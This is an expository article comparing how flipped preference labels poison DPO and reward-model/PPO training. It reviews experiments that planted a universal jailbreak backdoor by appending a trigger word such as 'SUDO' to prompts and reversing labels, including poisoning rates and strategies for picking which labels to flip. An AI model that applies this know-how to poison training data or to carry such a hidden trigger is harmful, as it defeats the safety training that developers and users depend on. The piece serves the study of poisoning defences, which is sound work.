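# Flipped preference labels in direct preference optimization and in reward-model pipelines

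## How the two kinds of preference training use a label

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one in each pair. After many thousands of comparisons, the developer adjusts the model so that it writes more responses like the marked ones. Researchers mostly do this in one of two ways. In the older method, they first fit a separate model, called the reward model, to score responses roughly as the human judges would. They then train the language model against those scores, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In the newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), they fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

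Both kinds of training depend on accurate labels. An attacker who reverses enough of them can train the model towards behaviour that the developer meant to train away. An attack on DPO is usually said to need fewer reversed labels than an attack on the two-step pipeline. The usual evidence is that *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of comparisons an attacker must reverse at 0.5 percent for DPO and at least 4 percent for PPO. Judging that claim requires knowing what each kind of training does with a single label.

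Preference training is now only one part of the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with a September 2026 edition, divides this later training into supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with checkable answers. Reward models and DPO both belong to preference training. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) wrote in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the most capable models are almost always trained with a reward model, though the model reports they cite for this date from 2023 and 2024. Flipped labels cannot enter training with verifiable rewards. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that GRPO, a popular algorithm for this training,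 scores answers with a fixed rule and uses no preference labels.

### Comparisons and the people who label them

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the two-step pipeline standard. Forty hired contractors ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from those rankings.

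Most of the poisoning experiments use data from Anthropic. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model. At each turn, the worker typed a message, saw two replies, and continued the conversation from the one they picked. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, while workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. Training on the harmlessness data therefore treats the reply they didn't pick as the preferred one. Poisoning experiments usually use the "harmless-base" split, the part Anthropic collected first, which has 42,537 comparisons in the version Pathmanathan and colleagues used.

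False labels can get into such a dataset in several ways. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a paid annotator who lies. A liar could go unnoticed in this kind of annotation. Bai and colleagues did not filter their workers by the quality of their labels. They spot-checked the workers' writing instead, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. When Anthropic's researchers later looked at the labels, they agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time.

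A company with a chatbot can also ask its users which of two replies they prefer, but then anyone who can open an account can submit a false answer. A developer may instead use existing data. Rafailov and colleagues expected DPO users to want to reuse public preference datasets, and a developer who downloads one inherits any changes that its compilers, or anyone else with access to the file, made to the labels. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers often get preference data from third parties and cannot always verify it.

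### Flips, triggers and rates

A *label flip* reverses the label of one comparison without changing either response. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a news article, and one response is accurate while the other contains an invented quotation. An honest labeller marks the accurate summary as preferred. After the flip, the summary with the invented quotation is marked as preferred instead. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, stress that such an attack does not change the size of the dataset, because the attacker only relabels existing comparisons. An attacker who can add new comparisons has much more freedom. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse that stronger attacker in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, and their results do not apply to flips without further argument.

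The *poisoning rate* is the share of training comparisons that the attacker has altered. In the harmlessness split, which has 42,537 comparisons, a rate of 0.5 percent is about 212 comparisons and 4 percent is about 1,700. A conversation in Anthropic's data typically contains about four comparisons, so 212 comparisons are equivalent to about fifty conversations.

Bai and colleagues mention that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 percent of their data, an average of 4 percent each. If the same proportions held within the harmlessness split, a typical member of that group labelled about 1,700 comparisons there and could have flipped 0.5 percent of the split's labels by reversing one in eight of their own. If the reversals were random, the worker's expected agreement with Anthropic's researchers would have dropped from 63 percent to about 60. So one dishonest annotator could reach the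 smaller of the two well-known figures while still labelling most comparisons properly. Reaching the larger one would take such an annotator's entire output, or several people acting together.

Many of the attacks also involve a *trigger*, a word or phrase added to prompts so that the trained model misbehaves only when it appears. A *triggered attack*, which much of the literature calls a backdoor attack, flips labels on prompts to which the attacker has added the trigger. The attacker hopes the model will pass every ordinary test because those prompts lack the trigger. An *untriggered attack* flips labels without changing the prompts, so the attacker has to shift the model's behaviour on prompts that anyone might type.

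A triggered attack requires more access because the attacker has to edit the prompt as well as the label, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider it less practical for that reason. In Anthropic's collection, though, the same worker wrote the prompt and judged the replies, and so had that access. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving the two jobs to different people as a precaution.

An attacker may flip comparisons drawn at random (*random flips*) or choose them for their expected effect (*selected flips*). An annotator who sees only their own work can make random flips. Selected flips generally require access to the whole dataset and a way to estimate which comparisons matter most, such as a model already trained on the clean data. Triggered and untriggered attacks can each use either kind, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which combination produced it.

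### The reward model and the second step

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some assumption about how preferences relate to quality. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

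$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50 percent, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. The model thus allows for honest disagreement, because judges will often pick the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses.

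Nobody can observe the rewards themselves, so the first step of the reward-model pipeline estimates them. The developer usually takes a copy of the SFT model and replaces its final layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts this reward model, $r_\phi$, to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the loss for one comparison is

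$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *margin*. A large positive margin makes the loss small, and a negative margin makes it large.

A flip swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, which changes the sign of the margin. If the reward model favours the honest answer by a margin of 2, the flip raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13. Training can reduce that loss only by bringing the two scores closer together or by reversing their order. Because the same parameters score every response, this also changes the scores of similar responses. If the margin is only 0.1, the flip raises the loss from 0.64 to 0.74. This difference suggests why an attacker might select which comparisons to flip.

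In the second step the developer trains the language model itself. The literature calls it the *policy*, written $\pi$, and treats it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The goal is a policy with a high average reward that stays close to the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model from which training started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

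KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. To compute it here, one draws responses from the new policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and log 2, or about 0.69, when every response the new policy produces is twice as probable as it was under the reference policy. It grows without limit as the new policy shifts towards responses that the reference policy would almost never have produced.

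$\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving the policy away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Text comes in discrete words, so the developer cannot simply differentiate this objective and follow its gradient. Instead, the policy repeatedly writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the words of high-scoring responses somewhat more probable and those of low-scoring ones less so. The labels play no direct part in this step. Rando and Tramèr expected this to make poisoning harder, because the attacker can neither choose nor label the responses that the policy writes during PPO, and a false label can influence the policy only through the scores of a reward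 model trained on it.

### How DPO folds the two steps into one

DPO starts from the same penalized objective. For any given reward function $r$, that objective has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

The policy $\pi_r$ is the reference policy with the probability of each response multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. It is optimal because, for each prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_r$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi_r$.

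In the formula, the effect of a reward difference also depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. The higher-reward response ends up about 2.7 times as probable as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as probable with $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Pathmanathan and colleagues used in most of their DPO experiments.

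Nobody can use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by turning the formula inside out. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Every reward function therefore corresponds to a policy, and one can read the reward off the policy up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the *difference* between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the awkward term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label that mentions only the policy being trained and the reference policy. Putting it into the reward model's logistic loss yields the DPO loss for one comparison:

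$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The *implicit reward* is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. It is positive for a response that has become more probable since training began and negative for one that has become less probable. The whole bracket is DPO's margin. It corresponds to the reward model's margin, and flipping the label reverses its sign in the same way.

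Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Rafailov and colleagues emphasize that the update is largest where the implicit reward currently ranks the two responses in the wrong order. The reward model's loss uses the same logistic function and so weights comparisons in the same way, but its updates change scores rather than the probabilities of text. DPO trains only on responses already in the dataset, two per comparison, so the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training.

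### Where the two pipelines ought to agree

DPO thus solves the same problem as the reward-model pipeline without training a separate reward model, and under ideal conditions the two produce the same policy. Swamy and colleagues proved a version of this that is relevant to poisoning. They assume that training finds the exact optimum, that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and that the policy class contains the best policy. They also set $\beta$ to 1 for simplicity. Under these assumptions, the two pipelines have the same optima on any given dataset, even one with few comparisons that cover the possible responses poorly.

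The proof doesn't require the labels to be correct, so although Swamy and colleagues were not writing about attacks, their result also applies to a dataset with 212 flipped labels. Both pipelines would fit the same corrupted preferences and produce the same corrupted policy. If it really takes fewer flips to corrupt DPO than a reward-model pipeline, the cause must be some difference between these ideal conditions and actual training.

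Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which the two-step route beat DPO on ordinary, unpoisoned data, which could not happen if the ideal held. One source of this gap is a mismatch in what the reward model and the policy can express. Developers often build both from the same network, but Ouyang and colleagues paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

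In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out how such mismatches affect performance when comparisons are unlimited and optimization is exact. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class does not contain the ideal policy, the two-step pipeline does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases strictly better. If only the reward model falls short, DPO has the advantage. If both fall short, either method can do better, unless the reward and policy classes match, in which case the methods perform equally well.

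The two pipelines can also perform differently when data is limited, even if the model classes are correctly specified. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only $k$ out of $d$ features of a response affect its true reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model trained to find a sparse solution has an error of roughly $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, these are about $35/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. These results are for unflipped labels, so they don't establish which pipeline a given number of flips would damage more.

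The optimization is also never exact in practice. PPO runs for a limited number of steps and learns only from responses that the policy happens to write, so a reward model may score some kind of response very highly without affecting the policy, if the policy never writes one. DPO's loss involves only the responses in the dataset, and many policies can fit those equally well while differing on everything else. Under Swamy and colleagues' theorem, both pipelines have the same set of best policies, but the choice of pipeline can still affect which of those policies a real training run ends up near.

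## A reward model corrupted at 0.5 percent and a PPO policy that held until 5 percent

The 4 percent threshold that people quote for PPO comes from an experiment by Rando and Tramèr, who reported 5 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite that experiment to compare PPO with DPO, and variously give its threshold as at least 4 percent, 3–4 percent and 4–5 percent. In the original runs, a policy trained with 4 percent of the comparisons flipped still gave safe answers when the trigger appeared.

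Rando and Tramèr did this work in 2023 on the 7-billion and 13-billion parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, Meta's open models of that year. Both are far weaker than current models. The 5 percent figure comes from one training pipeline at two small sizes, and Rando and Tramèr asked for tests on larger models and better data.

### A trigger meant to work on any request

Rando and Tramèr wanted a *universal* backdoor, a trigger that would unlock harmful answers to any request, including requests on topics missing from the poisoned data. They contrast this with an earlier attack on supervised fine-tuning by Wan and colleagues, which needed only about 100 poisoned examples but taught the model a much narrower behavior, such as writing negatively about one chosen entity.

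A simulated dishonest annotator picked comparisons at random from Anthropic's harmlessness split, added the trigger word "SUDO" to the end of each prompt, and flipped the label. The remaining comparisons kept their honest labels and still trained the model to behave safely when the trigger was absent.

Rando and Tramèr first fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on the preferred responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, including the harmful responses that the flipped labels marked as preferred. They then trained reward models on the harmlessness comparisons, and finally ran PPO for one pass through the prompts. They used 7B reward models for policies of both sizes to save computation.

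PPO used the same prompts as the reward model, as in Anthropic's own procedure, and Rando and Tramèr call this assumption crucial. It lets each poisoned comparison affect the result twice. The flipped label corrupts the reward model, and the triggered prompt appears again during PPO, where the policy can write a harmful response and receive a high score for it. One epoch of PPO includes about 2,100 triggered prompts at a poisoning rate of 5 percent and about 212 at 0.5 percent. If a developer used fresh prompts for PPO, the trigger would presumably never appear, and the policy would get no training on it. The poisoning rate in this experiment therefore sets both how many labels are flipped and how often the policy is trained on the trigger.

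### The reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once in their original form and once with the trigger added to every prompt. They counted a comparison as correct if the model scored the human labeller's preferred response higher.

The 7B reward model trained on clean data scored 73.1 percent on the original prompts and 73.3 percent with the trigger, so the word had no effect of its own. After 212 flips, or 0.5 percent, accuracy with the trigger dropped to 42.5 percent. At 5 percent it was 28.2. Accuracy on the original prompts stayed between 74.0 and 74.6 percent at every poisoning rate, marginally above the clean model's, so a developer who checked the reward model on an ordinary test set would have seen nothing wrong. The 13B reward model went from 76.3 percent to 45.1 and then 28.7. (In their introduction Rando and Tramèr give the drop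 at 0.5 percent as 75 to 44, which matches the average of the two sizes.)

Tossing a coin would give 50 percent, so the reward model was already worse than useless on triggered prompts at the lowest rate. The practical floor is about 26 percent rather than zero. A reward model that agrees with the human labels 74 percent of the time would, with every ranking reversed, agree with them 26 percent of the time. Suppose the trigger reverses the ranking in a fraction $f$ of comparisons and leaves the rest alone, regardless of whether the original ranking was right. With clean accuracy $a$, the accuracy on triggered prompts is then

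$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f.$$

Under this rough model, 42.5 percent corresponds to reversals in about 65 percent of comparisons, and 28.2 percent to reversals in about 95 percent. This also explains why the attacker gained only one more point by doubling the rate from 5 to 10 percent, since there were almost no comparisons left to reverse.

Accuracy doesn't measure how large the wrong margins are, which matters because PPO uses the scores themselves. Rando and Tramèr compared each pair's margin with and without the trigger. The two margins were positively correlated in the clean reward model. Poisoning made the correlation negative, and more strongly so at higher poisoning rates. In pairs where the harmless response had scored much higher without the trigger, adding the trigger now put the harmful response well above it.

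The choice of trigger made little difference at this stage. Six other strings, including one that was a single token, gave similar results.

### The policy

To test the policy, Rando and Tramèr ran 224 random prompts from the test set, each with and without the trigger. The policy always chose the most probable next token. A 7B reward model trained on clean data then scored the responses for harmlessness. They deleted the trigger from the prompt before scoring, so any difference in score had to come from the response.

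With unpoisoned data, PPO made the answers much more harmless than SFT alone had, and adding the trigger changed nothing. The backdoor first appeared at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, for both sizes of policy, and was more pronounced at 10 percent. Rando and Tramèr inferred this from the distributions of scores with and without the trigger. They did not count how many of the 224 prompts drew a harmful answer, so there is no attack success rate to compare with those in later work.

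The published sample answers show the change more clearly. At 1 and 4 percent, both policies answered triggered requests with a short refusal or an apology. At 5 percent, the 13B policy often complied, while the 7B policy tended to ramble and sometimes got stuck repeating itself. At 10 percent, both complied almost every time, but the 13B policy often agreed to the request without adding any information. A low harmlessness score here shows that the policy had stopped refusing, but is weaker evidence that anyone could have used the answer.

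The average score on prompts without the trigger stayed level as poisoning increased, which Rando and Tramèr take as evidence that the attack would be hard to detect. This is less convincing at the highest rate, 10 percent, because those policies answered nearly every trigger-free sample prompt with only an ellipsis. An ellipsis is harmless, so the average didn't fall, but a developer who read a few dozen answers would have suspected a problem. The unpoisoned policies also answered poorly, though. The 7B one replied "Sorry, what?" to most of the same prompts.

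The reward model's accuracy alone does not easily explain the threshold. With the trigger present, accuracy was 30.4 percent at the 4 percent poisoning rate and 28.2 percent at 5 percent. At 4 percent, then, the reward model already ranked most triggered pairs the wrong way round, yet the policy trained on its scores still refused. Rando and Tramèr point to two other quantities that grow with the poisoning rate, the size of the reward model's wrong margins and the number of triggered prompts in PPO. Each triggered prompt gives the policy another chance to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it, but their number rose only from about 1,700 to about 2,130 between the two rates. A jump between two such similar settings could in principle be an accident of particular training runs. Both sizes of policy changed at the same poisoning rate, which makes that less likely, but this evidence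 is weaker because both depended on 7B reward models.

Five percent is also a low estimate of the poisoning needed for a dependable backdoor. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, describes a contest in which teams searched five poisoned LLaMA-2 7B models for their hidden triggers. The organizers used the same attack but poisoned 25 percent of the data to ensure that every backdoor was strong. When a clean reward model scored the five models' responses, their averages ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 without the triggers and from −5.1 to −12.1 with them. The drops ranged from 7.6 to 14.9 points. Each model had its own trigger, so either the trigger's wording or chance made a twofold difference to the policy even at this rate. Such a difference was not expected from the reward-model tests with different triggers.

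### What brought the threshold down to 3 percent

Two changes let the attack succeed with 3 percent of the comparisons, about 1,280 of them. The first was a second epoch of PPO. The policy then saw about 2,550 triggered prompts over the whole run, more than the roughly 2,130 in the one-epoch run at 5 percent, but its backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the total number of triggered prompts the policy sees. The reward model probably also contributed to the weaker backdoor, since its accuracy with the trigger was 38.2 percent at the 3 percent rate, ten points higher than at 5 percent.

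With the same flipped labels, the attack succeeded or failed depending on how many epochs the developer ran PPO for. This complicates comparisons between PPO and DPO, because the number of epochs is an ordinary training choice unrelated to the attack.

The second change was to poison only conversations about a single harmful topic, murder. At a 3 percent poisoning rate, the trigger worked well on requests about murder and much less well on others. In an online summary of the work, Rando and Tramèr put the threshold at at least 5 percent for a universal backdoor and about 3 percent for a narrow one.

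They also added the helpfulness data to the reward model and PPO training. They suspected that a policy trained only to be harmless might learn to dodge every question, and that this could be hiding the backdoor. The extra data did not change how far the backdoor generalized.

### Flips picked by reward gap

Rando and Tramèr also simulated an attacker who scores every comparison with a clean reward model and flips those in which the harmless response outscores the harmful one by the widest margin. These flips raise the reward model's loss the most. The table gives reward-model accuracy with the trigger present, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

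| Poisoning rate | 7B, random flips | 7B, largest reward gap | 7B, single topic | 13B, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 30.4 | 29.1 | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 27.2 | 26.9 | – | 28.4 |

With 0.5 percent of the data poisoned, choosing the examples by reward gap made a weaker attack than choosing them at random (49.1 percent against 42.5, where lower is stronger). At 3 percent it made a stronger one (29.0 against 38.2), and from 4 percent upwards the results were nearly the same. Rando and Tramèr describe the two attacks as very close.

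The apparent advantage of selected flips over random ones at 3 percent may not be real. With about 2,200 test comparisons, the sampling error on each figure is only about one percentage point, too small to explain a nine-point difference. But results also vary between training runs, and the published figures don't show the spread over repeated runs. In the 13B reward model, random flips at the same rate lowered accuracy to 29.5 percent, about as low as selected flips did in the 7B model. The 7B run with random flips could have kept an unusually high accuracy by chance.

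There is less evidence for the full pipeline. Rando and Tramèr plotted the result of reward-gap selection at a 3 percent rate, but they discuss only the single-topic attack in their text and don't list reward-gap selection among the things that lowered the threshold. Pathmanathan and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that reward-gap selection did not make poisoning PPO more efficient. They found that DPO, by contrast, was much easier to poison with flips selected by a related score. If they are right about PPO, selected flips at 3 percent reversed the reward model about as thoroughly as random flips did at 5 percent, but did not produce a backdoor in the policy. That would fit the result for random flips at 4 percent, which also largely reversed the reward model without producing a backdoor in the policy.

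### Explanations and limits

Rando and Tramèr call the pipeline surprisingly robust and suggest two explanations. One is that the attacker doesn't control what the policy writes during PPO. This fits the gap between the two stages better, although they ran no experiment that isolates it. The other is that the pipeline tolerates noisy labels, because human annotators often disagree about which response is better and any method that works on their labels must cope with many wrong ones. This explanation is weaker because the reward model is the only part of preference training here that learns directly from labels, and 212 flips were enough to corrupt it.

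Rando and Tramèr describe a rate of 5 percent as possibly impractical for a real attacker. But a real annotator would have some advantages over the simulated one. The responses in Anthropic's data came from Anthropic's models, not from LLaMA-2. In a live collection, the annotator would see responses from the model being trained, could learn which prompts draw harmful text out of it, and could write more of those. Rando and Tramèr accept that the attack might work differently in that setting. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels, which made the attack easier.

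Rando and Tramèr found that PPO easily produced useless or badly formatted text, so they added examples of such text to the reward model's training data as rejected responses. They also tuned the number of training iterations and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. These settings control how far training can move the policy to increase reward, so other choices could well have produced a different threshold.

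The poisoned SFT data could have helped the attack considerably. Before PPO began, the model had already trained on triggered prompts followed by harmful responses, so the reference policy was not clean. PPO can reward a harmful response only if the policy writes one, and a model that has seen such responses after the trigger is more likely to do so. Rando and Tramèr found no backdoor that carried over to new prompts and topics in 7B models trained only with SFT on data with 5 and 10 percent poisoning. They explain in a footnote that they poisoned this stage for simplicity and that the attack also works when the SFT data is benign. But when Sanderson and colleagues later tested a different model with clean SFT data, the attack had no meaningful success after PPO, even with 5 percent of the preference data poisoned.

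## DPO steered by 0.5 percent of the comparisons

The 0.5 percent figure comes from Pathmanathan and colleagues, who tested DPO with the dataset and triggered attack that Rando and Tramèr had used on PPO. They first posted the work in June 2024. A conference version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), followed in April 2025.

In their experiments, an attacker who uses a trigger and picks which comparisons to flip can damage a DPO-trained Llama 2 about as much by flipping 0.5 percent of them as by flipping 4 percent at random. This is a narrower claim than the one people usually quote. Both figures are for attacks on DPO. The figure for PPO comes from Rando and Tramèr's experiment, which used random flips, a different training schedule and a different test of success.

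### Three models and two measures of harm

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They set β to 0.1 in most runs. They measured the results after two, three, four and five epochs, at poisoning rates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 4 and 5 percent.

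For each trained model, they collected responses to 200 test prompts and scored them in two ways. First, GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's usage policies. A refusal scores 1, and a warning or harmless generalities score 2. A response scores 3 if it goes along with the request without caution but contains nothing flagrant, 4 if it includes clearly prohibited content, and 5 if it complies in full.

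The second score came from a reward model fitted to the unpoisoned comparisons. For triggered attacks, the measure was how far this score dropped when the trigger was present. A larger drop means the trigger made the responses more harmful.

Both results are averages, which makes them hard to convert into an attack success rate. An average rating of 3.4 could mean that nearly every response was somewhat bad, or that the model complied fully with 60 percent of the requests and refused the rest.

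### Random and selected flips

To select which comparisons to flip, Pathmanathan and colleagues ranked them by margin, which measures how strongly a DPO model trained on the clean data favours the honest answer. They then flipped the comparisons with the largest margins. Rando and Tramèr's reward-gap selection uses the same idea, but with an ordinary reward model instead of DPO's implicit one.

The table gives the results after five epochs. Each cell shows the result for random flips first and selected flips second. Higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

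| Poisoning rate | Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | Llama 2, reward drop | Mistral, reward drop | Gemma, reward drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 / 2.28 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.08 | – |
| 0.5% | 2.26 / 3.42 | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 2.20 / 3.46 | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.80 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.43 / 4.24 | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
| 5% | 2.93 / 4.32 | 4.26 / 5.80 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

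At 0.5 percent, random flips had no visible effect on any of the three models. Llama 2's rating of 2.26 was no higher than at 0.1 percent, where the attacker had altered only 43 comparisons. Flipping selected comparisons at 0.5 percent raised the rating to 3.42, nearly the same as the 3.43 that random flips reached at 4 percent. This similarity is the best support for the claim that 0.5 percent is enough.

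The reward drop supports the claim less well. On Llama 2, selected flips at 0.5 percent lowered the reward by 2.46, against 3.02 for random flips at 4 percent. On Mistral and Gemma, the drop was only about half that from random flips at 4 percent (1.62 against 3.01, and 2.49 against 5.25). One percent would be a safer figure, since selected flips at that rate matched or beat 4 percent of random flips on Mistral and came very close on Llama 2 and Gemma. Selection therefore cut the number of flips needed about fourfold across the three models, and the eightfold reduction implied by 0.5 against 4 percent holds for only one model on one of the two measures.

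The ratings are also somewhat noisy. When Pathmanathan and colleagues raised the share of random flips from 4 to 5 percent, Llama 2's GPT-4 rating fell by half a point, even though the reward drop grew from 3.02 to 4.26. With 200 prompts, sampling error on a difference between two average ratings is at most about 0.2, so the fall probably reflects differences between training runs or between the two scoring methods. The near-tie between 3.42 and 3.43 is therefore partly luck. The gap between random and selected flips at 0.5 percent is much more reliable, because it exceeds a full point on the GPT-4 scale and also appears in the reward scores of all three models.

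Pathmanathan and colleagues tried more elaborate ways of choosing which comparisons to flip, but none worked better than choosing by margin. Selecting comparisons by the direction in which each pushes the model's weights during training beat random selection but did worse than the margin. When they used this direction to narrow down a larger set of high-margin comparisons, the reward drop on Mistral with 1 percent of comparisons flipped shrank from 4.57 to 2.82. Spreading the flips over different kinds of prompts, in case the high-margin comparisons covered only a few topics, made little difference.

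### Epochs and β

The 0.5 percent result depends on training for several epochs. After two epochs, selected flips raised Llama 2's rating only to 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random flips. It then climbed to 2.61, 2.96 and 3.42. Mistral's reward drop after two epochs was 0.29, slightly less than random flips produced. Gemma was affected sooner, with a reward drop of 2.65 after two epochs and a peak of 3.17 after three. Longer training did not make random flips more effective at this rate on any of the models.

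With 1 percent of the comparisons selected and flipped, two epochs of training produced large drops for Mistral (3.59) and Gemma (5.33), but a drop of only 1.32 for Llama 2.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that lower values of β made poisoning more effective on Llama 2, though at much higher poisoning rates of 4 and 5 percent. They explained that a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference policy. DPO's margin equals β times the change in the log-odds between the two responses, so to give a flipped label a margin of 2, training has to shift those log-odds by 2 when β is 1, but by 20 when β is 0.1. With a small β, the policy therefore has to change a great deal before it fits a false label well, and training keeps changing it until it does. The same is true of honest labels, so a developer who raises β to limit an attack also weakens the effect of the genuine comparisons.

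*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that an attack with a much higher poisoning rate had limited success on new prompts in a different set-up. Two models received one epoch of DPO with LoRA on Anthropic's data, with 10 percent of the comparisons poisoned. Afterwards both gave the response the attacker wanted more often on new prompts, but the effect was much stronger on the training data, where they favoured the attacker's response in 98.7 and 99.6 percent of the poisoned comparisons. A policy can evidently learn to rank a bad response above a good one without often writing such responses.

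### Why a trigger makes flips cheap

Without a trigger, selecting which comparisons to flip was far from enough to make the attack practical. On Mistral, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip about 25 percent of the comparisons, or some 10,600, even when they selected them, and this had about the same effect as flipping 50 percent at random. Random flips with a trigger were clearly more effective than selected flips without one.

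The 50 percent benchmark corresponds to reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves them with no information about which response is better. A model trained on such data learns no preference between harmful and harmless responses. So in the untriggered case, the attacker gained roughly as much from corrupting a quarter of the dataset as they would have from making the safety labels meaningless.

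The reason for the difference is that untriggered flips have to compete with honest labels on similar prompts. Suppose that honest labellers would always prefer a refusal on some kind of request, and that an attacker flips a share $p$ of those labels. The logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring the refusal equals its share of the labels, $1-p$. The best-fitting margin in favour of the refusal is therefore

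$$m^* = \log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With 0.5 percent of the labels flipped, this margin is 5.3. With 25 percent flipped it is still 1.1, and it reaches zero only at 50 percent. Below that point, the flips weaken the model's preference for the refusal but don't reverse it. Selected flips can lower the margin further because they target the comparisons that contribute most to the preference, but the rest of the data still pushes the model toward the refusal.

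A trigger removes this opposition because no honest labeller has judged a prompt containing it. On triggered prompts, $p$ is therefore 1, whether the attacker has altered 212 comparisons or 2,127. The formula then gives no finite margin, and training strengthens the preference for the harmful response with every epoch. The model can stay accurate on the honest comparisons because it can learn to behave differently when the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr's reward models reversed their rankings on triggered prompts but stayed as accurate as before on ordinary ones.

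This argument applies equally to DPO and to a reward model, since both use the logistic loss. It explains why triggered attacks need fewer corrupted comparisons than untriggered ones, but gives no reason to expect DPO to be more vulnerable than the two-step pipeline.

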